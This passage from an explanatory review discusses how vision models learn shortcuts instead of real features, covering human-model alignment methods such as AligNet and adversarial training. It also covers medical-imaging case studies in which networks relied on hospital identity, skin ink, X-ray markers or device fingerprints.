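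Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use more context than they report. If so, a map of what people say they use is an imperfect record of human features. The comparison is also weakened because the workers who ranked the segments did not know that anyone would use their ranking for a guessing game. In addition, SHAP ranked nearly all the segments for VGG19 but fewer for the other networks, and the unranked segments appeared in random order, which may account for some of VGG19's lead.

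### Why a human-looking map proves little

An attribution map shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not which features in those parts. If a network classifies the image of a cat with elephant skin, a map that highlights the cat's body does not show whether the network used the outline, the skin, or a pixel pattern that nobody can see. A developer who sees the highlighted cat may wrongly conclude that the network recognises cats as people do.

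*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) shows how a close match between human and model attention can mislead. The researchers recorded where 49 people looked in 200 photographs. Some participants described the whole scene, and others described what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers then trained four captioning models on the same tasks and extracted the models' attention weights, which determine how much each region of a photograph contributes as the model writes a caption.

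Two models that wrote captions with LSTMs, an older design, matched human gaze best. Their agreement with people reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between one person and another, compared with 47% to 74% for two models that wrote with transformers. But the LSTM models' maps were diffuse and changed less with the task than people's did. The correlation between maps for the two tasks was about 0.75 for one LSTM model and 0.77 for the other, compared with 0.66 for people. Even the higher percentages represent a low level of agreement, because individual people agreed only weakly with one another, with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.27.

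Maps can also give people too much confidence in their own understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 377 people about six models. Some participants studied example pictures and heatmaps for one of a model's internal features, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, but they agreed least about what its features were. It also had the lowest score for predicting locations, at 71, where 50 is chance. The highest score was 86, for a standard classifier.

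Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that made a model's features easier to understand. Agreement with people about broad similarities predicted this, but overlap between the regions important to the model and those people attend to did not. The result is tentative because it rests on only six models, but it gives some reason to prefer measures of agreement about similarity to measures of overlap between regions.

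The same problem arises with text. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) compared the passages that people marked as important for answering a question with those marked by several machine methods. The two sets overlapped by only 21%, and the machine-marked passages were more scattered.

### Picking the odd one out

Representational alignment is agreement between a model and people about which items are similar. The usual test is the odd-one-out task, such as the earlier choice between a fox, a starfish and a cat. The task requires no object names or feature list, yet a person's choice still reveals which properties matter to them.

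A model can do the task because it turns each picture into a list of numbers. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score s. The model keeps the most similar pair together, and the remaining picture is its odd one out. Researchers often convert the three scores into probabilities:

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk))

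Here i, j and k are the three pictures, and s_ij is the similarity of the two left when k is removed. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. No model can match every choice, because people disagree. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. The practical limit for matching those choices is about 67%.

### Changing the training data

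The most direct remedy for a known shortcut is to change the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bird photographs have the expected background, the same proportion as for the shortcut in the earlier two-feature calculation. If a developer swaps the backgrounds of 400 of the 900, evenly across the classes, half of the 1,000 photographs will have the expected background. The background's log-odds drop from 2.20 to 0, and the best possible model gives it no weight.

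Developers who can't edit the pictures can instead give each of the 100 counterexamples nine times the weight in training. This becomes risky when counterexamples are rare. If there are only 10, each needs 99 times the weight, and a large network may memorise them.

Both methods require someone to know about the shortcut and record which pictures contain it. Editing can also introduce a new shortcut. If a developer edits more pictures of one class than another, the network may learn to detect the cut edges or compression artefacts left by the editing software. More general changes, such as blur, altered colours or repainted textures, don't require a list of shortcuts. But the cue-conflict experiments showed that these changes can make a network favour shape over texture without making it much better at using the arrangement of parts.

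### Adversarial training

Adversarial training targets non-robust features. Instead of the average penalty on the pictures as they are, it minimises the average penalty after the most harmful permitted change to each one:

(1/n) · Σ max over δ in Δ of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

For each picture, the software looks for a permitted change δ that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible, usually in a few small steps. It then adjusts the network to give the right answer to the changed picture. Using a feature that permitted changes can reverse no longer lowers the penalty, so training does little to reinforce its use.

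There are good reasons to think adversarial training makes networks more human-like. It has made model metamers easier for people to recognise, and it makes networks respond less to patterns people can't see. But it protects only against the changes in Δ, the set used in training, so a network can withstand every tiny change to an image's pixels and still identify cows by the grass around them.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether adversarially trained networks draw the boundaries between categories where people do. Using four such networks, they searched an image generator's output for pictures on which two networks confidently disagreed; one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures.

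People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the networks' answers predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The networks' low figures are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they seem, because the four networks had to average 50%. Each picture had two possible answers and the two networks disagreed, so exactly one of them matched any given person. The figures do show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

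A fairer comparison used 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other's choices 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. But it shows that resistance to small changes and agreement with people are separate properties, so developers need to test both.

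### Supervising where a model looks

Another remedy adds a penalty when a model relies on regions that people ignore:

total penalty = classification penalty + λ · (difference between the model's map and the human map)

The human map can come from eye movements, clicks or a doctor's outline of a lesion. The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the match between the two maps. The method is suited to correcting shortcuts that lie away from the object, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. If a model relies on the marker, its map will differ from the doctor's outline, and training will push the model to rely less on that corner.

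The penalty does not help when the wrong feature and the right one are in the same place. For example, a network that identifies elephants by their skin already relies on the part of the image that shows the elephant. The penalty also acts on the map, which is only an estimate of what the model uses, so training might improve the map more than it changes the model. The kimono experiment suggests that a map of the regions people pick can leave out useful evidence, and a model that had to match the map would lose that evidence too.

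### AligNet: training on human similarity judgements

Similarity judgements can guide training without specifying any region. The most developed example is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. *Nature* published the work in November 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Most image models place pictures of similar dog breeds close together, but they are less systematic about broader relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. One standard classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Human judgements could correct this, but even millions of them are too few and cover too few pictures to train a large network directly. The researchers therefore used the human data to train a teacher model, which then produced as many judgements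 as they needed.

The teacher was SigLIP, a network that had learned from pictures and their captions. It turns each picture into a list x of 1,152 numbers. The researchers left the network unchanged and trained only a transformation of its output, x′ = Wx + b, to make its odd-one-out choices match those in THINGS. They also trained the teacher to divide its probabilities among the options where people would probably disagree. A penalty kept the transformation from disturbing fine distinctions that the network already made. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.24% to 61.7%.

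The researchers then applied the teacher to the ImageNet photographs and sorted them into clusters of related pictures. They drew 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probabilities that the teacher gave to the three possible answers. These sets and probabilities are the AligNet data. Using more sets did not further improve results on other tasks.

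The last step, called distillation, trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each set, the penalty is

Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the teacher gives to picture k as the odd one out, and qₖ is the student network's probability. Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 70%, the fox 20% and the cat 10%, while the student gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. The penalty is then 1.17. If the student moves to 50%, 30% and 20%, the penalty falls to 0.09, and it reaches zero when the two match. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values, so that it does not forget what it knew.

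To test the students, the researchers collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. The table shows how often the students agreed with the majority answer, as a range from the lowest student to the highest. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Pictures in the set | Before AligNet | After AligNet | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
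| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains came on broad relations, as the researchers had expected. A model can score higher than a person here because it only has to predict the majority answer, from which individuals sometimes differ. The student models' uncertainty also became more like people's, and for sets from broadly different categories its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In a further test, every participant sided more often with an aligned network than with an unaligned one when the two disagreed.

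Alignment also improved ordinary performance. When trained on one labelled example per class, the students did better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. They also did better on four tests in which the training and test pictures came from different subtypes of the same class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that this gain is comparable to those from methods designed specifically for robustness.

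These are out-of-distribution tests, so the gains are evidence that the students learned features that work more widely. The gains do not show which features changed. Part of the improvement may come from the teacher's much broader training, since one of the students that gained most had learned only from ImageNet.

### Fewer labels, more context

Later work suggests that networks can learn human-like similarity without human judgements. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into a few very broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. To make eight classes, they took the three directions along which CLIP's responses to the photographs varied most and split the photographs in half along each one.

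Networks trained with eight classes agreed with human similarity judgements better than networks trained with 1,000 classes, and better than every large pretrained model in the comparison. They did so for 82% of the 1,854 objects in THINGS. The advantage remained even when the eight-class network was trained on only 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the total, and the 1,000-class network was trained on all of them. Networks trained with eight hand-defined classes, based on whether things were natural or artificial, small or large, and indoors or outdoors, also did better than those with 1,000. Networks trained with classes based on raw pixel values did not, so the broad classes have to be meaningful.

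High agreement with people's similarity judgements does not show that a model can make fine distinctions, such as between a harmless mole and a melanoma. A network that learned only eight broad groups may match those judgements closely, but Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising finer categories requires further learning.

People's judgements also change with context, while most models represent a picture with the same list of numbers in every context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog, since the other two are vehicles. When people saw the three pictures alongside a deer, they picked the canoe, because the other two contained animals. The researchers added a small network that uses the context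 picture to change how much each feature counts towards similarity, and the model then picked the canoe too. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%, including in networks that AligNet had already aligned.

*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) bears on the earlier explanation that children learn shape because their vision serves many tasks. The researchers trained a model on thousands of small tasks. In each one, the model had to work out a hidden rule, such as whether a picture showed a small animal, from a short series of examples. It received no human judgements, but its representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the representations of the four networks it was built on. A model that learned the same tasks without having to work out new rules usually did less well. The need to learn new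 tasks quickly may therefore matter more than the number of tasks.

Post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training, can make it more or less human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that one form, AligNet, raised every student model's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS, with relative increases of 21% to 74%. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports the opposite effect for ordinary post-training, which teaches language models to follow instructions or to reason. In almost every comparison, the original model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version. The average effect was smaller for models that also process pictures than for reasoning models.

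### Whether closer alignment makes a model safer

The best argument that alignment improves safety is that aligned models perform better in new conditions. AligNet's gains on ImageNet-A and on shifted data support this argument, and the link between broad similarity and understandable features suggests that people might also find aligned models easier to predict. But these results are all averages, and a model can improve on average while still relying on a shortcut that causes harm.

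AligNet could easily leave such a shortcut in place. People's judgements about everyday objects contain no information about whether a marker on an X-ray should affect a diagnosis. The method is also designed to preserve fine distinctions that the network already makes, which may include the distinction between X-rays with and without the marker. Adversarial training could leave the shortcut in place too, because it guards against changes far smaller than a marker. To find out whether a remedy has worked, a developer has to remove or alter the suspected feature and check whether the answers change, as suppression tests do for shape and texture.

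Human-like features can also be the wrong goal for training. Radiologists made poor use of the early sign of cancer in mammograms until researchers filtered the images. Training a model to copy radiologists' judgements or to stay within the areas they mark would do little to teach it that sign. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on undamaged tissue slides but raised it on degraded ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that perfect alignment may be undesirable, because human judgement is flawed and varies between people and cultures.

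Differences between people and models are useful when the two work together. Liu and colleagues found that a simple method for combining human and machine answers did better than people alone, models alone or pairs of models. Alignment may also make models more like one another. The ways the AligNet students organised pictures became much more similar after the training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models and found that those that organised pictures more like the others did also predicted human similarity judgements better. If alignment also makes models' errors more alike, a second model becomes less useful as a check on the first.

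Suppose a doctor and a model are each wrong on 10% of cases. The share of cases they both get wrong is 0.01 + 0.09κ, by the formula for error consistency. With the κ of 0.17 from the earlier example, that share is 2.5%. If training makes the model's errors more human and raises κ to 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. The model is as accurate as before, but the number of cases that both the doctor and the model get wrong has more than doubled.

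## Medical imaging: shortcuts, and real signals doctors cannot see

A medical image records how a hospital works as well as what is wrong with the patient. Technicians X-ray the sickest patients in bed with portable machines, dermatologists mark the moles that worry them in pen, and each hospital has its own equipment and image markers. Any of these differences can help predict a diagnosis, which gives a model many possible shortcuts. Medical images also contain real information that doctors do not use, so a developer can't just discard every feature that a doctor would not recognise.

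Most of the studies below report an AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's identity

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

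A drop like this can have several causes, including differences in patients and labelling. Testing the same network separately on each of the two systems its training images came from gave stronger evidence of a shortcut. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. A network can score so much higher on the mixture than on either set alone only if it benefits from telling the two sources apart.

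The hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. The study's figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia images in the joint test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Because the rule gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86.

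The joint network was no worse at Indiana than networks trained at a single system, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, but its score on images from the systems it was trained on was misleading. The researchers also set the network's threshold on each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. It then wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the joint test, but 77% both at Indiana and on the NIH images alone.

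To test whether unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospital systems. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each system varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
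| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The home score rose as the imbalance grew in either direction, while the score at Indiana fell. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are uncertain. But when the two home systems had equal pneumonia rates, the gap between home and Indiana almost disappeared.

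A version of the network trained to recognise the hospital identified over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The hospital would still have been identifiable without the token, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

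Training and testing at one hospital does not avoid this either. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed. They noticed this obvious difference only when they looked through the images themselves.

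### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how this ink affected a melanoma detector trained on more than 120,000 images and already approved as a medical device in Europe.

The study involved only one hospital. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles with and without ink, then cropped the marked pictures to leave only the mole. Because the moles were the same, differences between patients or labels could not explain a change in the results. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

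| Pictures | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Benign moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. The AUC fell only slightly because it measures ranking, and the ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike. But a patient's result depends on whether the score passes a fixed threshold, and many more benign moles passed it when ink was present. Cropped pictures gave better results than uncropped pictures of unmarked skin, so something else around the moles may also have caused errors, although cropping also makes the mole appear larger.

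Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training pictures of melanomas often included ink. This seems likely, but they did not check it. The network missed no marked melanoma in this test, so the error was in the safer direction. The harm would be needless worry and surgery.

### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

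In the usual training data, the images with COVID-19 and those without it came from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 images in this case all came from an existing collection, assembled from scientific publications and websites, while all 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from the NIH. A network could therefore get every answer right by recognising the source. Giving counterexamples more weight would not have helped, because the data contained none.

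The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. These networks also did well on new images from the sources they were trained on and badly on images from elsewhere. The Spanish X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while those with it came from several hospitals.

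DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so network size did not cause it. Some of the Spanish patients may have tested positive without any visible signs in their lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Because such maps can mislead, the researchers also swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's odds of disease by about a million in the image without COVID-19 and reduced them by a factor of about 280 in the other. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that these changes were far larger than chance would explain. Moving the shoulders to the top of an image, where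 they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

In another test, the researchers trained image-generating networks to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like those with it, and the reverse. The networks altered the markers and borders, but they also changed how opaque the lungs looked, as real disease does. The data therefore contained a core feature that a network could learn, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that this feature accounted for only a minority of the performance.

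Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of networks and found that better data mattered more than better design. The team recommended that every hospital in a study contribute images both with and without the disease. Less obvious shortcuts may still remain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Zhang and colleagues proposed training separate "detective" networks to find such shortcuts in a data set.

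### Machines of the same make

These studies are several years old, but newer kinds of imaging have the same problem. In photoacoustic imaging, a laser sends pulses of light into the body, and the tissue that absorbs them gives off ultrasound. The images show, among other things, how much oxygen the blood carries. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied 295 people, 153 of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two machines of the same model.

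Broken sensors, noise and other quirks left different traces in each machine's images. The researchers repaired or reduced the faults they could identify, which made the two machines' images look much more alike. A network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 when given only a 3-by-3-millimetre patch of tissue. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77, so the machine was a far more available feature than the disease, in the sense used earlier.

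Bender and colleagues then varied how strongly the choice of machine correlated with the disease in the training data. They measured this with the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one fully determines the other. If half of the people are ill and half of all the people are examined on each of two machines, a φ of 0.5 means that 75% of the people on one machine are ill, compared with 25% on the other.

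Networks trained at that level did well when the test images had the same imbalance and progressively worse as it weakened or reversed. They tended to classify people scanned on one machine as ill and people scanned on the other as healthy. This bias was visible even at a φ of 0.25 (62.5% and 37.5%). An imbalance of that size could easily arise if one hospital treats sicker patients than another, or by chance in a small study. When φ was 1 or −1, the networks' predictions depended entirely on the machine.

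Balancing the training data removed the bias, although the network's early layers still contained information about the machine. Bender and colleagues explain this by distinguishing an attribute's detectability (whether a network can recover it from the image) from its utility (whether it helps predict the label). Repairing the images did not reduce detectability enough to help. Balancing the data reduced utility to zero, but it also made the training set smaller because the researchers had to leave out some patients.

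Only one of the two machines was a version certified for sale in Europe, which may explain some of the difference between them. Using a single machine does not rule out shortcuts, however. If researchers examine the healthy volunteers first and the patients a year later, a model can tell the groups apart by how much the sensors have aged.

### Checking the data and the questions

Developers can look for such attributes before they train a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration presented in 2026. Its full name, Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing, refers to the same two properties, utility and detectability. In one set of medical images, it rated height, width and year of collection as the attributes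 most likely to cause bias. In a set of health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors, clinical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

An automatic check can test attributes that few people would think to examine, such as the width of a picture. Width might predict the diagnosis if, for example, a cancer clinic and a general clinic used different cameras. But the tool can only check attributes that someone has recorded, so it could not have flagged Mount Sinai's reversed images unless the records included the storage format.

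Tests for multimodal models can contain shortcuts of their own. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues gave leading models questions from widely used medical tests without the accompanying images. The models often still chose the right answer. A question that mentions a patient's age, symptoms and travel history may leave only one plausible option, and the question may also have been in a model's training data.

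This result means that a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can read scans, though it doesn't prove that the models ignore an image when they have one. Because the fault is in the questions, newer models can benefit from it too. The remedy is to report the score without images next to the ordinary score and give credit only for the difference.

### Race from an X-ray, sex from a retina

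Medical images can contain information that even specialists cannot see when they look for it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists know of no sign of race in a chest X-ray. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they stayed accurate on images from other hospitals.

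The researchers tested whether the networks could have inferred race indirectly, from differences between groups in average body weight, breast density or the frequency of some diseases. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each reached 0.61. These scores are far too low to explain the networks' accuracy.

The networks could still predict race when the team filtered out the fine detail or the broad differences in brightness, or cropped the images to different parts of the body. They could even do so from some heavily filtered X-rays that people no longer recognised as X-rays. The signal is therefore not confined to one place or one level of detail, which would make it very hard to remove.

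Nobody has a full explanation. Race in a medical record is a social category that correlates with differences in ancestry, living conditions and medical care, any of which might affect an image. Differences in how hospitals take and process images could also contribute, as they did in the pneumonia study.

Sex is easier to interpret, since it has many known effects on the body. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues predicted a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information.

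Korot, Pontikos and colleagues repeated the result with a different network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of new photographs from the British collection it had trained on and in 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. In the hospital photographs, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. So much of the drop between the two sources came from diseased eyes, and the fovea is probably one of the places where the sexes differ.

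### Unequal errors, and corrections that do not travel

A network trained to detect disease in X-rays may use a patient's race or sex as a shortcut. *The Limits of Computer Vision, and of Our Own* (McDonough, 2024) describes a 2021 MIT study in which a chest X-ray model was more likely to miss disease in Black, Hispanic and female patients, and in patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The researchers suggested that the model had picked up biases from the medical records used to train it.

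In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, skin pictures and retinal photographs. They measured how well each network's internal responses revealed the patient's race, sex or age, as well as its fairness gap, which is the difference in error rates between groups. Networks that encoded more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they used the group in their diagnoses.

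Several training methods could close the fairness gap at the hospital that supplied the training data, with little loss of accuracy. But a network that was fair there was often unfair at another hospital. The networks that stayed fairest at new hospitals were often those that encoded the least information about a patient's group, rather than those with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

Suppose one hospital examines most of its older patients on a worn machine that lowers every disease score by 10 points, so the network misses more disease in older people. The developer corrects for age instead of the machine by adding 10 points to older patients' scores, and the miss rates become equal. At a second hospital, patients of all ages use the same machine, so the correction raises older patients' scores for no reason, and they get more false alarms than younger patients do.

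A network that encodes a group does not always treat it unfairly, however. In the photoacoustic study, the balanced networks still held information about the machine but treated people scanned on either machine alike. Finding that a network can recognise groups is therefore only a reason to check for unfairness, which a developer has to do by measuring each group's error rates at each new hospital.

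### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

When a network detects a disease using a feature no doctor knows, three kinds of evidence help show whether the feature is a real sign of the disease: whether it works at other hospitals, whether anyone can explain how the disease would produce it, and what happens when researchers remove it. Each can mislead if taken alone.

Stability across hospitals is the easiest to check. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later X-rays from the model's home hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections, which had different patients and a different mix of machines. The model did much better than the networks that DeGrave and colleagues audited. The result is still modest because, at a fixed threshold, the model detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases at each site.

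A model can score equally well at new hospitals and still rely on a shortcut, if the shortcut exists at those hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the machine took the X-ray, at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube will do well at any hospital where the images include treated patients. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need help, because they have no tube yet.

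A lower score at a new hospital does not prove that a model used a shortcut either. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), a classifier of chest CT scans had an AUC of 88.8% on scans from the same collection as its training data and 81.7% on scans from an outside hospital. The drop might come from a shortcut, but it might also come from differences in the patients, the scanners or how the findings were labelled.

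Tracing what caused a feature to appear in an image can show that it is a shortcut. A chest tube appears because a doctor has already recognised the disease and inserted the tube. A core feature comes from the patient's body and doesn't depend on anyone having recognised the disease. One useful check is therefore whether the feature is present before a doctor has acted. The early sign of cancer in mammograms passes because it appears in images taken years before anyone found a lesion, whereas surgical ink fails because a dermatologist draws it after becoming suspicious.

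CXR Lung-Risk predicts lung cancer years ahead from an ordinary chest X-ray. Michael Lu and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital trained it on X-rays from more than 40,000 people without symptoms. It identified people at high risk whom the US Medicare screening rules would miss. Lu doubts that this is superhuman and told McDonough, "There's nothing on the images that a human couldn't see." He thinks a trained radiologist could probably do as well, but radiologists normally look for present disease and have no reason to estimate future risk.

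Even so, predicting lung cancer before it develops doesn't show which features the model uses. It could be relying on signs of age, since an X-ray reveals a person's approximate age and lung cancer is more common in older people. To show that the model has found a signal beyond known risk factors, researchers would have to compare people of the same age, sex and smoking history and check that its scores still separate those who later develop cancer from those who don't.

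Researchers can remove the feature in two ways, which answer different questions. They can alter the image and give it to the same network, as in the experiments with ink and markers. If the answer changes, the network was using the feature. Or they can train a new network on images without the feature. If the new network does equally well, the feature was unnecessary, though it might still be a real signal, as with the fine detail that Makino and colleagues blurred out of mammograms. Both methods need a control such as DeGrave's random patches, because any alteration can disturb a network.

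Some features are too widespread to remove from the images. Models could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, and could still detect race after every filter researchers tried. Researchers can instead balance the data so that the feature no longer helps predict the diagnosis. When Zech and colleagues trained their network on data with equal pneumonia rates across hospitals, it scored 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. Those figures are probably a fairer measure of its ability to recognise pneumonia than the original 0.931.

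The tests can also give conflicting results. The signal for race is stable across hospitals and remains after nearly every attempt to remove it, yet nobody can explain it. It is a real signal about the patient's recorded race, but that does not make it a core feature of any disease. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, so a developer has to repeat the tests for each diagnosis.

### Judging an output without seeing its basis

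A doctor who reads that an X-ray suggests COVID-19 will normally assume the model found signs of it in the lungs. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave describes a model that instead detects that the patient is elderly and infers a higher risk. The inference is not wrong, but the doctor doesn't know the model made it.

The doctor may count the same fact twice. Suppose that 10% of younger patients with certain symptoms have the disease, compared with 25% of older ones. The odds are 1 to 9 for the younger patients and three times as high, 1 to 3, for the older ones. An older patient's lungs show no evidence for or against the disease, but the model detects the patient's age from the image and reports that the image triples the odds. The doctor, who has already allowed for age and put the risk at 25%, triples those odds to 1 to 1 and now believes that the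 risk is 50%, although the image has added no new information.

Doctors also misread images, which limits how well they can catch a model's mistakes. According to McDonough, radiologists make errors on about 4% of all images and up to 30% of abnormal ones. In one experiment, radiologists searched for small nodules in lung scans into which researchers had pasted a picture of a gorilla. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of a nodule, but 83% of the radiologists missed it, including some who looked straight at it. A model that detects different things could therefore be a valuable second reader, even if it makes odd mistakes. But in another study, some radiologists did worse when they used AI.

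A model's false alarm about a mole can lead to an unnecessary operation for the patient, and a missed pneumonia can delay treatment. If a shortcut depends on a clinic's equipment, the errors will also affect some patients more than others. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gives the example of a skin-cancer model that relies on the rulers and good cameras of a specialist clinic. People who use it at home with a smartphone have neither, so the model may underestimate their risk.

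The studies described here suggest that shortcuts could harm patients, but none reports that one did. They tested models on stored images or on pictures taken for research. The melanoma detector was approved for sale, but its false alarms occurred in an experiment. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors relied on laboratory tests and hospitals worried about liability. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

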